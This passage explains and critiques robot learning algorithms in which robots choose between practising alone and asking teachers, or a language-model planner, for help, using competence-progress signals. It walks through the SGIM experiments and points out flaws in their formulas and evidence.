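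They found an explanation in the shape of the movements. In the human demonstrations, each joint turned steadily in one direction, and the curves from different demonstrations looked like scaled versions of each other. The robot teachers' movements had no such pattern. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the human set came from random movements (p < 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰). Because the human movements were so alike, they occupied a small, dense part of the 25-dimensional space of movements. A robot exploring this part can blend two known movements and expect a result between theirs, which it could not expect from blending two unrelated movements.

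The robot therefore benefited from learning which kind of movement to explore, even when it could not reproduce any demonstration exactly. But the evidence comes from one person and one task. The human set was only slightly better than the consistent robot set, and the researchers worked out why afterwards. Their explanation doesn't depend on the teacher being human, so a program that produced equally regular movements might help just as much.

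### Deciding when to ask: SGIM-IM

With SGIM-D, the robot receives the same number of demonstrations whether or not it needs them. Nguyen and Oudeyer's *Whom Will an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner Choose to Imitate from?* introduces SGIM-IM (Interactive learning at the Meta level), in which the robot requests demonstrations itself. The algorithm divides learning into episodes. At the start of each one, the robot chooses between practising alone and learning from one of its teachers. It measures its competence at the episode's goal before and after the episode, and adds the difference to a list for the strategy it used.

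Let $w_i$ be the average of the last 20 entries in the list for strategy $i$, and $c_i$ a weight for the cost of that strategy. After a starting phase in which it tries everything, the robot picks strategy $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \min\!\left(0.9,\ \max\!\left(0.1,\ \frac{c_i\, w_i}{\sum_j c_j\, w_j}\right)\right).$$

The limits of 0.1 and 0.9 keep the robot from abandoning any strategy completely. The weight is 10 for a teacher and 1 for practice. The researchers intended it to discourage requests for help, but the printed rule multiplies progress by the weight, which would encourage them.

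The test of SGIM-IM used a simulated air-hockey table. The puck always started in the same way, and the robot had to hit it so that it struck a chosen point on the far edge. An obstacle made part of the edge hard to reach. Fourteen numbers described the path of the mallet and one described the outcome. One simulated teacher had demonstrations for the three-quarters of the edge that was easier to reach, and another had demonstrations for the last quarter, behind the obstacle.

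After 10,000 movements, SGIM-IM's error was almost ten times smaller than SAGG-RIAC's. Most random movements miss the puck, so a single demonstration of a hit is very useful. SGIM-D, which received a demonstration every 50 movements, did about as well as SGIM-IM, so choosing when to ask did not make the robot more accurate in this test. It did free the teachers from keeping to a schedule.

The robot's requests rose at first, when it needed to find out how to hit the puck. They then fell and rose again in the second half of the run, as the robot's progress from practising alone slowed. The robot asked the teacher with the wider range more often. Requests to the teacher who could get behind the obstacle peaked slightly at around 6,500 movements, when the error had stopped falling. Nguyen and Oudeyer suggest that the robot had by then learned the easy part of the edge and was turning to the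 hard part, but say that more runs are needed to establish this.

SGIM-IM keeps one list of results per teacher, covering every kind of goal, so the robot learns which teacher has helped it more lately but not what each one is good at.

### Choosing the goal, the strategy and the teacher together: SGIM-ACTS

SGIM-ACTS (Active Choice of Teacher and Strategy) keeps a separate record for each kind of goal. Nguyen and Oudeyer organise it in three levels. At the top level, the robot chooses a strategy, including the teacher if there is one. At the middle level, it chooses a goal. The bottom level searches for a movement that reaches the goal and returns how much the robot's competence improved. The robot makes the top two choices together by picking a region of goals paired with a strategy, so "backhands with the first coach" and "backhands alone" are separate options.

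An episode has a fixed length, and what happens in it depends on the strategy.

When practising alone, the robot picks a goal at random in the chosen region and tries to reach it. It uses the same kind of search as in the fishing experiment, combining random movements with refinements of movements it already knows.

To mimic a teacher, the robot picks a goal and asks the teacher for help. The teacher gives the demonstration whose result is closest to that goal. The robot finds which of its own movements is most like the teacher's and repeats it several times with small random changes. It then checks whether it has got better at reaching the goal.

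When the robot emulates a teacher, it takes the result of the teacher's demonstration as its goal. It then searches for a movement that achieves this result, as it does when practising alone.

Emulation differs from practising alone mainly in who sets the goal. When the robot asks a teacher for something to emulate, the teacher picks a demonstration at random, as Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013) explain in *Strategic Robot Learner for Interactive Goal-Babbling*, a shorter account of the same work. A robot that chooses emulation because it has worked well for one kind of goal may therefore end up practising another kind. It still records its progress under the right region, that of the goal it actually attempted.

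### From competence to progress

At the end of an episode, the robot calculates how much it has improved. Let $\gamma_1$ be its competence at the goal before the episode and $\gamma_2$ its competence afterwards. The robot divides the change by $n$, the number of movements it tried, which gives progress per movement. It also divides by $|T_i|$, the size of the space of outcomes of that type. Without this step, outcomes measured on a large scale, such as the distance of a throw, would swamp those measured on a small one, such as an angle. The quantity that matters is therefore

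$$x = \alpha_p\,\frac{\gamma_2 - \gamma_1}{|T_i|\; n},$$

where $\alpha_p$ is a constant, set at 1,000 in the experiment. This is close to Schmidhuber's before-and-after comparison, with an episode of practice in place of a single experience and competence in place of prediction.

Nguyen and Oudeyer then pass the change through a function they call "sig". The formula they print is

$$\text{progress} = 2\left(\mathrm{sig}\!\left(\alpha_p\,\frac{\gamma_1-\gamma_2}{|T_i|\; n}\right) - 1\right), \qquad \mathrm{sig}(x) = \frac{e^{x}+e^{-x}}{2}.$$

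This cannot be what they intended. The name suggests a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends, but the expression is a hyperbolic cosine, a U-shaped curve that grows without limit. It gives the same score for a gain as for an equal loss, about 22,000 whether the term in brackets is 10 or −10.

The sign is also inconsistent, since the equation subtracts the later competence from the earlier one and the pseudocode does the reverse. The confusion probably comes from the definition of competence. Nguyen and Oudeyer define it as the distance between the goal and the result, which falls as the robot improves, but they also state that a high value means good competence. These faults appear in both the journal article and the preprint.

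What they describe in words is a score that is highest where the robot improves fastest. The standard sigmoid, with the bracket moved, provides one:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-x}} - 1 .$$

This measure is 0 when nothing has changed and approaches 1 for a large gain and −1 for a large loss, so a single lucky episode cannot outweigh all the others. But it is a reconstruction, and anyone who wants to repeat the experiment has to guess which version the researchers' program used.

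### From progress to interest

The robot averages its most recent progress scores for each pair of region and strategy, and divides the average by the strategy's cost weight $\kappa(\sigma)$. The result is the *interest* of region $R$ under strategy $\sigma$:

$$\text{interest}_R(\sigma) = \frac{\text{mean of the last } \delta \text{ progress scores in } R \text{ under } \sigma}{\kappa(\sigma)} .$$

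The cost weight can stand for the time and energy a strategy takes, or for how willing a teacher is to help. If a teacher has a weight of 2 and practising alone has a weight of 1, learning from the teacher must produce twice as much progress to be equally interesting.

The robot chooses its next episode in three ways that resemble SAGG-RIAC's, but it now picks a strategy as well, and the proportions differ:

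- In 5% of episodes, it picks both the goal and the strategy at random.
- In 70%, it picks a region and strategy with a probability that rises with their interest, and then a random goal within the region.
- In 25%, it picks a region and strategy in the same way, but sets a goal close to the one in that region at which it has done worst.

When interest guides the choice, the robot applies R-IAC's selection rule to every available pair of region and strategy, using interest in place of learning progress. Suppose the tennis player wants to improve her backhand and has four options. The progress scores are invented.

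| Option | Recent progress | Cost weight | Interest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise alone | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 17% |
| Emulate the backhand coach | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Mimic the backhand coach | 0.08 | 2 | 0.04 | 33% |
| Mimic the serving coach | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 | 0% |

Mimicking the serving coach has brought more progress than practising alone, but its cost is twice as high, so it ranks last in interest. The rule subtracts the lowest interest from all the others, so the player will try this option again only in a random episode. Random episodes make up 5% of the total, compared with the 20% of goals that SAGG-RIAC chooses at random, and she divides them among all her strategies and shots. If the serving coach learned to teach backhands, the player might take a long time to notice.

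The robot divides its goals into regions much as SAGG-RIAC does, but it splits a region once it has tried more than ten goals there with the same strategy. It generates several random ways of making the split and keeps the one with the highest value of

$$|R_1|\cdot|R_2|\cdot\left|\,\text{interest}_{R_1}(\sigma) - \text{interest}_{R_2}(\sigma)\,\right| ,$$

where $|R_1|$ and $|R_2|$ are the sizes of the two parts. If a coach helps with short backhands and not with long ones, the robot will tend to put the boundary between them. The price is that it has more records to keep, with fewer episodes in each. With seven strategies and 20 regions, for example, it has 140 averages to estimate.

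### Throwing and placing a ball

Nguyen and Oudeyer tested SGIM-ACTS on a simulated arm with one joint, which held a ball and released it at the end of each movement. Each movement was defined by 14 numbers, seven accelerations and their durations. The robot had to learn two kinds of outcome. One was throwing the ball to a given distance and height, with a wall in the way that the ball could bounce off. The other was placing the ball at a given angle, which required nearly stopping the arm there before letting go. Placing was harder because the robot controlled only the arm's acceleration, and very few combinations of accelerations leave the arm at rest.

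The robot had three simulated teachers. A thrower had learned to throw with SAGG-RIAC. A placer used an equation to place the ball at any angle. A "misread" placer had the same skill, but the robot saw two of the seven accelerations in this teacher's demonstrations with the wrong sign, to simulate the correspondence problem. The robot could mimic or emulate any of them, or practise alone, and so had seven strategies. The cost weight was 2 for every strategy that involved a teacher and 1 for practising alone. Each run lasted 8,000 movements, with a test on a fixed set of outcomes after every 1,000.

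SGIM-ACTS had a lower average error over the two kinds of outcome than random movement, SAGG-RIAC, and robots that asked a single teacher for help at regular intervals and always used it in the same way. It was also the best at each kind on its own.

The robot hardly needed a teacher for throwing. Random movement and SAGG-RIAC both did well, and so did learning from the thrower, while robots that learned only from a placer kept a high error. Placing depended much more on the choice of teacher and strategy:

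| Teacher | Mimicking, for placing | Emulating, for placing | How SGIM-ACTS used the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrower | High error | High error | Seldom asked for help with placing |
| Placer | Low error | Low error | Mimicked and emulated for placing |
| Misread placer | High error | Low error | Emulated as often as the placer, seldom mimicked |

The clearest evidence that the robot chose sensibly is how it learned from the placing teacher, whose demonstrations it misread. Nobody told it about the misreading. It made little progress when it copied his movements and more when it aimed for the same results, so it kept learning from him but switched to the second approach. A method that gave each teacher one overall score could not have made that switch.

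Robots that only mimicked improved little after the start, and their error curves were almost flat. The researchers attributed this to a lack of exploration, since these robots kept asking for demonstrations in the same small part of the space.

Over the run, the SGIM-ACTS robot moved on to placing and spent a steadily larger share of its episodes practising alone. In the air-hockey test, by contrast, requests for help fell and then rose again. Nguyen and Oudeyer interpret the rise in solo practice as the robot needing its teachers less as it learned more. The cost weights also contribute, because they halve the interest of every strategy that involves a teacher. Every run used the same weights, so the experiment does not show how much of the trend would remain without them.

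### What the simulated teachers leave untested

The three teachers were stored sets of demonstrations, so they supplied one immediately whenever the robot asked, and their quality did not decline during the run. A human teacher might refuse a request or become careless after many of them. She might also adjust her teaching in response to the robot's mistakes, which could make her more useful than a stored set.

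Nguyen and Oudeyer state that the costs were arbitrary constants. The weight of 2 was not based on measurements of anyone's time or patience, yet it determines how much progress a robot will give up to avoid bothering someone. Because the weight is constant, the hundredth request of the day also counts the same as the first. The researchers call for tests with physical robots and everyday users.

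It is also hard to tell from this experiment how much the progress signal itself contributed. Each rival method used only one strategy. The experiment did not include a robot that picked among the seven strategies at random, which would also have had the advantage of variety.

### Teachers who are bad or repeat themselves

Nguyen describes a 2013 test in which one robot chose its strategies by learning progress and another chose at random. One teacher gave varied demonstrations, and another repeated the same few. The robot that chose by progress did as well with the repetitive teacher as with the other, while the robot that chose at random did worse.

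The interest formula accounts for this. A robot's competence may jump when it first sees a demonstration, but by the fifth repetition it has nothing left to gain, so its progress falls to zero and its interest in the teacher falls too. The robot does not need to recognise that the teacher is repeating himself. The same mechanism steered the SGIM-ACTS robot away from the throwing teacher when its goal was to place a ball. SGIM-D has no such mechanism, but the robot's own practice protects it, because that practice makes up most of its movements and can improve on a clumsy demonstration.

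This robustness takes extra attempts, because the robot discovers that a teacher is poor only by asking him, and it has to find out again for each new region. These attempts are a small share of the total with three teachers and 8,000 movements, but they would be a larger share for a household robot with six people to choose from and time for a few hundred attempts. The tests also involved teachers who were consistently good or bad at something. A teacher who was right half the time would be harder to judge, since the average of a few recent scores would depend largely on chance.

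### A human helper for the iCub

In *Learning to recognize objects through curiosity-driven manipulation with the iCub humanoid robot*, Nguyen, Ivaldi and colleagues (2013) moved SGIM-ACTS from simulation to a physical robot with a human helper. The iCub learned to recognise objects on a table from different angles. In each episode, it chose an object and one of three ways to get a new view of it: push it, lift and drop it, or ask a person to handle it. The researchers again set the cost weight of each option arbitrarily.

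The robot was learning to see, using ready-made actions that its designers had given it. A companion paper, *Object learning through active exploration* (Ivaldi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013), describes these actions. To push an object, for instance, the robot reached for it from one side, moved its hand horizontally and then withdrew the hand. If sensors detected a collision, an automatic reaction interrupted the movement. The team also found that the way the robot handled an object directly affected how it perceived the object, so the choice of action mattered for learning.

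The researchers needed a measure of competence for recognition. After each action, a camera above the table took a picture, and the vision system compared it with all the views it had stored. It returned the two best matches, with a likelihood for each, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the number of views it had stored of each matching object, $n_1$ and $n_2$. The competence score was

$$\gamma = \begin{cases} n_1 p_1 - 1 & \text{if both matches were the right object}\\[2pt] \dfrac{n_1 p_1}{1+p_2} - 1 & \text{if only the best match was right}\\[6pt] \dfrac{n_2 p_2}{1+p_1} - 1 & \text{if only the second-best match was right}\\[6pt] -1 & \text{if neither was right.} \end{cases}$$

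Suppose the robot has stored ten views of a toy car, and the two likelihoods are 0.6 and 0.5. If both matches are the car, the score is 10 × 0.6 − 1 = 5. If the second match is a teddy bear, the score drops to 6 ÷ 1.5 − 1 = 3, because the robot came close to confusing the two.

The score rises with both the likelihood of the match and the number of stored views. Nguyen and colleagues included the number of views to reward the robot for gathering information about an object. The progress signal in this study is therefore partly a novelty signal, because a robot can raise its score by collecting new views of an object that it already recognises well.

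The robot learned to recognise the objects. It chose among the three strategies according to the progress each brought, and spent most effort on the objects that were hardest to recognise. Ivaldi and colleagues compare this with the way infants concentrate on the objects that give them the most information.

The person in this experiment handled an object when the robot asked, and the robot weighed the cost of asking against the progress it expected. The person also told the robot which object it was looking at, so that it could check its answers. The robot needed this information even when it pushed an object by itself, but the cost weights did not include it.

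## Long tasks: asking a person or a language model for the steps (SGIM-PB and SGIM-STAR)

The SGIM robots described so far learned tasks that take a single action, such as casting a float or throwing a ball. Most household jobs take several movements in the right order. Clearing a table means reaching for a cup, lifting it, carrying it and setting it down. A robot that practises all this as one movement is unlikely to succeed even once.

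### Why plain practice fails

Chaining movements makes the search much larger. On the industrial arm described below, 14 numbers describe one movement, so a chain of five takes 70. The robot also doesn't know how many movements a task needs. If its designers set a low limit on the number of movements, some tasks are out of reach, but a high limit makes the robot search an enormous space even for easy tasks.

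Competence progress gives no guidance on a long task until the robot has had some success, because a task it has always failed looks the same as an impossible one.

Letting tasks share their results helps a little. Duminy, Nguyen and Duhaut (2016), in *Strategic and interactive learning of a hierarchical set of tasks*, gave the humanoid robot Poppy a stylus and a tablet. It had to learn to touch a chosen point, draw a line between two chosen points, and draw such a line with a chosen length. The researchers counted every attempt towards all three tasks, whichever one the robot had aimed for. Its only teacher demonstrated touches, recorded on another Poppy whose joints did not quite match its own.

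The robot that used learning progress to choose between practice and this teacher did better than robots that only practised, only imitated or moved at random. It also drew longer lines than the robot that only imitated, although no demonstration contained a line. But each of these tasks took one movement, so the robot could draw a line by accident while trying to touch a point. It would almost never produce a five-movement sequence that way.

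### Breaking a task into steps

A *task breakdown* describes a long task as a sequence of simpler ones. For example, a robot can draw a line by moving the pen to one end and then to the other. Duminy, Nguyen and Duhaut give this example in *Learning a Set of Interrelated Tasks* (2019), where they call a breakdown a "procedure". Their robot used only two-step breakdowns.

The steps are outcomes, not movements. The robot has to supply the movements itself, from what it already knows. Let $M$ be its inverse model and $P$ its record of breakdowns. For a goal $\omega_g$,

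$$M(\omega_g) = \begin{cases} (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k) & \text{a sequence of movements it knows, or}\\[2pt] \big(M(\omega_1),\, M(\omega_2)\big) & \text{if } P(\omega_g) = (\omega_1, \omega_2). \end{cases}$$

The second line uses $M$ again, so each step can itself be broken down, and pairs are enough for long tasks. To move two objects, the robot moves the first and then the second. To move either one, it touches the object and then its destination, so three simple breakdowns give four movements.

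The search is also smaller if the robot looks for points to touch instead of movements. To slide an object across a table, it can search for two movements, described by 28 numbers, or for two points, described by four.

A breakdown only works if the robot can carry out the steps. To try a breakdown, the robot replaces each step with the nearest outcome it has reached before, then runs the stored movements one after the other, without checking that the first step worked before starting the second. Advice about which two points to touch is therefore useless to a robot that cannot yet touch a chosen point.

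### The four strategies of SGIM-PB

SGIM-PB (PB stands for Procedure Babbling) extends SGIM-ACTS to long tasks. The robot can practise alone or ask a teacher, and in either case it can work on movements or on ways of breaking tasks into steps.

| Strategy | What happens in an episode | Cost weight |
|---|---|---|
| Try movements | The robot tries random sequences of movements, or adjusts ones that came close | 1 |
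| Try breakdowns | It tries random pairs of steps, or adjusts pairs that came close | 1 |
| Ask for a movement | A teacher demonstrates the movements whose result is nearest the goal, and the robot repeats them with small changes | 10 |
| Ask for a breakdown | A teacher names two steps, and the robot tries them | 5 |

As in SGIM-ACTS, the robot favours pairs of region and strategy with high interest, which is recent progress divided by the cost weight. It thus uses competence progress to choose between practice and help, and between the two kinds of help. Duminy and colleagues chose the weights arbitrarily, but gave a breakdown a lower weight because they believe that naming two steps takes a teacher less time than demonstrating a movement in detail.

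The robot also needs a reason to keep its sequences short. When it looks for the best way to reach a goal, it compares candidates by

$$d(\omega, \omega_g)\,\gamma^{\,n},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the result and the goal, $n$ is the number of movements, and $\gamma$ is 1.2. The lowest value wins. Two movements that miss by 10 centimetres score 14.4, and four movements that miss by 8 centimetres score about 16.6, so the robot prefers the shorter sequence despite its larger miss.

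Without the two kinds of help, SGIM-PB becomes IM-PB (Intrinsically Motivated Procedure Babbling), in which the robot tries movements and ways of breaking tasks into steps on its own. Comparing IM-PB with SGIM-PB can show what the teachers add.

### A simulated arm with a pen and two joysticks

The first full test, in 2019, used a simulated three-jointed arm that could also move up and down. It could pick up a pen, draw on the floor, and push two joysticks that moved a video-game character, the left one horizontally and the right one vertically. Placing the character took four movements, because the arm had to reach and push each joystick in turn.

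Each movement was described by 13 numbers, so the four movements needed to place the character took 52. When the arm tried random sequences, it began with one movement and added a second with probability 1/2, a third with probability 1/4 and a fourth with probability 1/8. Only one random sequence in 64 was long enough to place the character, and most of those would have missed the joysticks.

Five teachers used a rule to compute a breakdown for any task the arm requested. Another five demonstrated stored movements, 85 in all. The researchers ran SGIM-PB, SGIM-ACTS and random movement 20 times each, and IM-PB and SAGG-RIAC 10 times each, for 25,000 attempts per run. After 500 attempts, SGIM-PB matched the average error that SAGG-RIAC, which practised without breakdowns or teachers, reached after 25,000. SGIM-PB's final error was significantly lower than that of SAGG-RIAC (p = 0.01) and SGIM-ACTS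 (p = 10⁻⁹).

On the hardest task, though, the teachers did not help. IM-PB placed the character at least as accurately as SGIM-PB, with no significant difference. Duminy and colleagues attribute this to the amount of practice, as the IM-PB arm set itself about 1,500 goals for the character and the SGIM-PB arm only 160. With teachers available, SGIM-PB made progress on many other tasks, and its progress signal kept it working on those.

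Demonstrated movements were more useful than breakdowns for the joysticks. A breakdown specifies where each step should end but not the path between, and if the hand strayed outside a joystick's small working area, the joystick sprang free and the attempt failed. SGIM-PB and SGIM-ACTS, which both had demonstrations, controlled the joysticks much better than the methods without teachers. IM-PB never found suitable breakdowns for the joysticks, whereas SGIM-PB found the right ones for every task that had any.

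### An industrial arm at an interactive table

In *Intrinsically Motivated Open-Ended Multi-Task Learning Using Transfer Learning to Discover Task Hierarchy* (2021), Duminy, Nguyen and colleagues switched to the right arm of Yumi, an industrial robot with seven joints in each arm. The robot faced a table that registered touches and displayed a blue disc and a green disc. The arm could move a disc by touching it and then its destination. Once both discs had moved, the table made a sound. Its pitch depended on how far the blue disc was from the nearest corner, its loudness on the distance between the discs, and its rhythm on the angle between them. In the physical version, the arm could also prolong the sound by touching the table again.

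Nobody told the robot these rules. It had to learn where to put the discs to make a chosen sound, and the relationship between their positions and the sound was not simply proportional.

#### In simulation

The researchers ran each method 10 times for 25,000 attempts, and each run took about a week. SGIM-ACTS could ask for 102 different demonstrated movements, covering every kind of task. SGIM-PB had only the 11 demonstrations of touching the table, plus teachers who broke all the harder tasks into steps.

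SGIM-PB overtook SGIM-ACTS after about 2,000 attempts and finished with the lowest error. The two methods did equally well on touching the table, where both had the same teacher. SGIM-PB was ahead on all the other tasks, most of all on placing both discs. Both methods also beat a learner that stored every demonstration and never practised.

Without a teacher, the robot failed at every task beyond touching. Neither IM-PB nor random movement ever moved a disc to a chosen place or made a sound. Duminy and colleagues conclude that imitation is necessary for complex tasks and does not just speed up learning. But in their earlier experiment with an arm, IM-PB learned to place the video-game character without a teacher. A safer conclusion is that some tasks are so hard to achieve by accident that a robot needs help to succeed for the first time, and that the number of steps does not determine which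 tasks those are.

The comparison with SGIM-ACTS was also uneven, because the teachers that broke tasks into steps computed an answer to any request, whereas the teachers of movements could offer only a fixed set.

#### On the real robot

The physical experiment removed that difference. SGIM-ACTS received 62 demonstrated movements. SGIM-PB received the nine that showed touching and, in place of each of the other 53, a breakdown that led to the same result. These figures count distinct demonstrations, and a robot could ask for the same one more than once.

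SGIM-PB did better than the other robot from about 1,000 attempts on. The two differed little on touching the table and moving the blue disc, and more on moving both discs and making sounds. On the longer tasks, then, breakdowns into steps helped more than the same number of complete movements.

Neither robot had a teacher for the prolonged sound, which takes five movements. SGIM-ACTS did not produce one in 20,000 attempts. SGIM-PB did, mostly by trying on its own to break the task into simpler ones. It found that it could make a short sound and then touch the table. It could do this because it had already learned to make sounds, partly from its teachers, so help with one task let it practise another.

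The comparison uses only one run of each method, because each run took a month. The large gap on the prolonged sound is unlikely to be luck, since SGIM-ACTS had no way to reuse what it had learned about sounds, but smaller differences between the two runs could be due to chance.

### Which help the robot asked for, and when

In the simulated Yumi experiment, the robot mostly relied on itself. For touching the table, it tried movements five times as often as it asked for a demonstration. Requests made up a larger share of its attempts on harder tasks, and for each task it usually asked the teacher who specialised in that task. It sometimes confused the teacher for placing both discs with the teacher for sounds, but both tasks involve moving one disc and then the other, so either teacher's advice was useful for both.

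Nguyen describes a general pattern in which the learner asks for movements on simple tasks and for breakdowns on composite ones. The Yumi experiments are weak evidence for this, because the researchers built the pattern into the choice of teachers. SGIM-PB could get demonstrated movements only for touching, and breakdowns only for everything else. The pen and joystick experiment is a better test, since each of the harder tasks had both kinds of teacher. For drawing lines, the arm often chose the teacher who gave breakdowns, even though another teacher had 25 demonstrated movements for the same task. But the cost weight for asking that other teacher was twice as high, which may explain some of the preference.

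The physical Yumi's choices also changed over time. It mostly asked for help at the beginning and later practised alone. After about 1,000 attempts it moved from touching and sliding single discs to the harder tasks, and it worked more on breakdowns than on movements. At around 13,000 and 17,000 attempts, it went back to trying movements on the easy tasks for a while. The researchers suggest that it needed to consolidate the basics before it could improve further, but with only one run, it is hard to tell whether these returns were due to chance.

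The shift towards practice fits the idea that help is most useful for a first success. Once the robot has moved a disc, it can vary what it did and measure its own progress. The cost weights also favour practice throughout, as they did in SGIM-ACTS.

### Asking along the way or getting everything at the start

A breakdown does not depend on the learner's body, so Duminy and colleagues tested whether a robot could start with everything another robot had learned instead of asking for help. They gave a simulated Yumi learning with its left arm all the breakdowns that a right-armed learner had tried in 25,000 attempts. A second left-armed learner started without any. Both could ask the usual teachers, whose breakdowns worked unchanged for the left arm. Only the demonstrations of touching had to be remade.

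Over 10 runs of 10,000 attempts each, the learner with the extra data was slightly ahead for the first 500 attempts, after which the two error curves overlapped. The learner with the extra data moved on early to placing both discs, but went back to touching the table at around 5,500 and 9,500 attempts, apparently because it had skipped the basics. It also copied a bad habit from the right-armed robot, which sometimes moved both discs when it only needed to move one.

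The experiment suggests that a robot that can ask teachers for help gains little from also having a large batch of data at the start. Duminy and colleagues take this as evidence that asking along the way is better than starting with a batch, but they did not test a robot that had the batch and no teachers.

All these teachers were programs or stored recordings. People are a natural source of steps because they can say "first the blue one, then the green one" without knowing how the robot's joints work. But the robot needs the steps as exact positions in a format its designers fixed beforehand, and people do not usually describe tasks that way.

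### A planner that makes its own map

One way around this problem is for the robot to divide its world into regions and for a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, trained on huge amounts of text, to translate between those regions and ordinary speech. *Leveraging LLM with Active Imitation Learning of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) tests this with a simulated four-legged robot, known as an ant, in a maze shaped like the symbol ⊃. The ant starts at the lower left and the exit is at the upper left. A wall separates them, so the ant has to walk right, go up around the end of the wall, and come back left.

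They built on STAR (Spatio-Temporal Abstraction via Reachability), an algorithm that Nguyen developed with Mehdi Zadem and Sergio Mover. STAR has three levels, each a reinforcement learner:

- The Commander picks a region of the maze to head for, and picks again after a fixed number of steps.
- The Tutor picks a nearer target on the way to that region, and does so more often.
- The Controller moves the legs at every step to reach that target.

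STAR starts with a few large regions and splits them as the ant learns which regions it can reach from which others. By the end of training, the regions are smallest around the tight corners, where the ant has to move carefully. A list of regions, like a breakdown, describes a long journey as a series of shorter ones, but the robot has worked out the possible steps itself.

### Can a language model use the map?

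Ma and colleagues first tested whether language models could translate an instruction into a path through these regions. They took the ant's regions at four stages of training and gave each model a sentence telling the ant to move right past the wall, then up, then left to the goal. The model had to return a list of region numbers. They scored the list against a path chosen by human experts, using a measure of sequence overlap in which 1 is a perfect match, and averaged the scores over four runs.

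| Stage of training | GPT o3-mini | Claude | DeepSeek | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (coarsest regions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stage 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Stage 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Stage 4 (finest regions) | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Every model scored perfectly on the coarsest regions and worse on the finest. With more regions, a path has more steps and more chances to take a wrong turn. A second test with o3-mini used 11 instructions, each repeated 10 times at every stage, and the average score again started at 1 and dropped slightly. Newer models would probably do better, so the trend matters more than the scores. Ma and colleagues used o3-mini for the rest of their work.

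### How SGIM-STAR chooses between its planners

In SGIM-STAR, the ant has two top-level planners, the Commander and a language model. The Commander learns by trial and error. The language model receives a text describing the ant's current region, the regions it could go to, the task, and some human knowledge about the task. Once either planner has picked the next region, the Tutor and Controller handle the lower levels.

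For the first $N$ decisions the ant picks a planner at random. After that it uses what Ma and colleagues call a progress signal. At each decision it records how much the reward $r$ has changed since the last one,

$$\Delta_t = r_t - r_{t-1},$$

and files the result under the planner that made the decision and the region $g$ where the ant was. It then adds up the recent changes for each planner $m$ in that region, giving less weight to older ones:

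$$\mathcal{P}^{(m)}_{g}(t) = \sum_{j=0}^{n} \alpha^{\,j}\, \Delta^{(m)}_{t-j},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Finally it picks the planner with the highest weighted total,

$$m = \arg\max_{m}\ \beta^{(m)}\, \mathcal{P}^{(m)}_{g}(t).$$

The scaling factor $\beta$ is 1 for the Commander and can be any value from 0 up for the language model. It is similar to the cost weight in SGIM-ACTS, except that the ant multiplies by it, so a lower value is meant to make the language model less attractive.

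This works only while the totals are positive. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 for the language model and both planners have a total of −4 in some region. The language model's total becomes −2, which is higher, so the ant picks the language model even though the factor was meant to make that choice less likely. With $\beta$ at 0, the ant would pick the language model whenever the Commander's total was negative.

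Unlike the SGIM-ACTS robot, the ant makes no random choices after the first $N$ decisions. It returns to the planner with the lower total in a region only when the other planner's total drops below that planner's.

### Results in the maze

Ma and colleagues trained each version for 5 million steps. They used six random seeds (repeat runs with different random starting conditions) for SGIM-STAR, STAR alone, and a version without regions, and three seeds for a version in which the language model made every top-level decision.

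SGIM-STAR reached the highest success rate, about 0.7, and varied least between runs. The language model alone levelled off at around 0.6 and made training four times slower. STAR alone often learned to solve the maze and then lost that ability partway through training, so its average success rate fell towards the end.

The version without regions kept one total per planner for the whole maze, as SGIM-IM kept one list per teacher. It improved at first and then had the same sudden collapses as STAR. Separate totals for each region therefore seem to matter for stability. This fits the results of SGIM-ACTS, where the best source of help depended on the goal.

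The lead over the language model alone is less certain, since the difference is only about 0.1 in one maze, with six seeds against three. The experiment also lacks a version that picks a planner at random at every decision. That would show how much of the gain comes from the signal and how much from having two planners, one of which can carry on when the other fails.

At the start of training, the ant used the Commander for nearly all its decisions. By the end, it used the Commander for about a third and the language model for the rest. Ma and colleagues explain that the language model needs a detailed map before its advice becomes useful. But in their translation test, the models made more mistakes on the finer maps. Both could be true if a coarse map is easy to read but too vague to guide the ant. The shift might also have come from the Commander, which tended to collapse partway through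 training when STAR was used alone. If it became unreliable here too, the ant would have turned to the language model even if the advice had not improved.

### What the signal measures

In *Bridging Symbols from Language and Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Active Imitation*, the version presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS 2025 conference, Ma and colleagues describe the switch between planners as driven by learning progress. The formula does not measure learning progress in the sense used so far. It compares the reward at one step with the reward at the step before, and in STAR the reward is the negative of the straight-line distance to the exit. If $s_t$ is the ant's position and $g^*$ the exit, then

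$$\Delta_t = \lVert s_{t-1} - g^* \rVert - \lVert s_t - g^* \rVert ,$$

which is how much closer the ant has just come to the exit. Without the discount $\alpha$, the sum over a run of consecutive decisions would simply be the distance gained over that run.

With this reward, the total shrinks only if the ant stops getting closer to the exit. An ant that already knows the maze perfectly therefore still collects a large positive total every time it walks down the last corridor, though it is learning nothing. Ma and colleagues expect both planners' totals to shrink in regions that the ant has explored well, which would push it towards new ones. That would happen if the reward measured improvement in skill.

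The signal can also penalise the right move. Suppose the exit is 6 metres directly above the start and the lower corridor is 8 metres long.

| Stretch of the correct route | Distance to exit before | Distance after | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right along the lower corridor | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Up past the end of the wall | 10 | 8 | +2 |
| Left to the exit | 8 | 0 | +8 |

In the first region, a planner that correctly sends the ant right gets a negative total, so it loses to a planner that leaves the ant pushing against the wall, which gets zero. A baby who wants the sweets above it has the same problem, because it must move away from them to fetch a chair. The signal that picks the planner doesn't account for later progress, but the ant still reached the exit in most runs, perhaps because the Commander learns from long-term reward and can therefore learn to take the detour.

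To measure competence progress, the ant could record how often it reaches the exit from each region under each planner, and compare its latest attempts with earlier ones. But a planner that always succeeded would then show no progress, and the ant would lose interest in it. That makes sense when a learner is deciding what to practise, but SGIM-STAR's rule decides which planner should steer now. A measure of current results is reasonable for that purpose, even if SGIM-STAR's is short-sighted.

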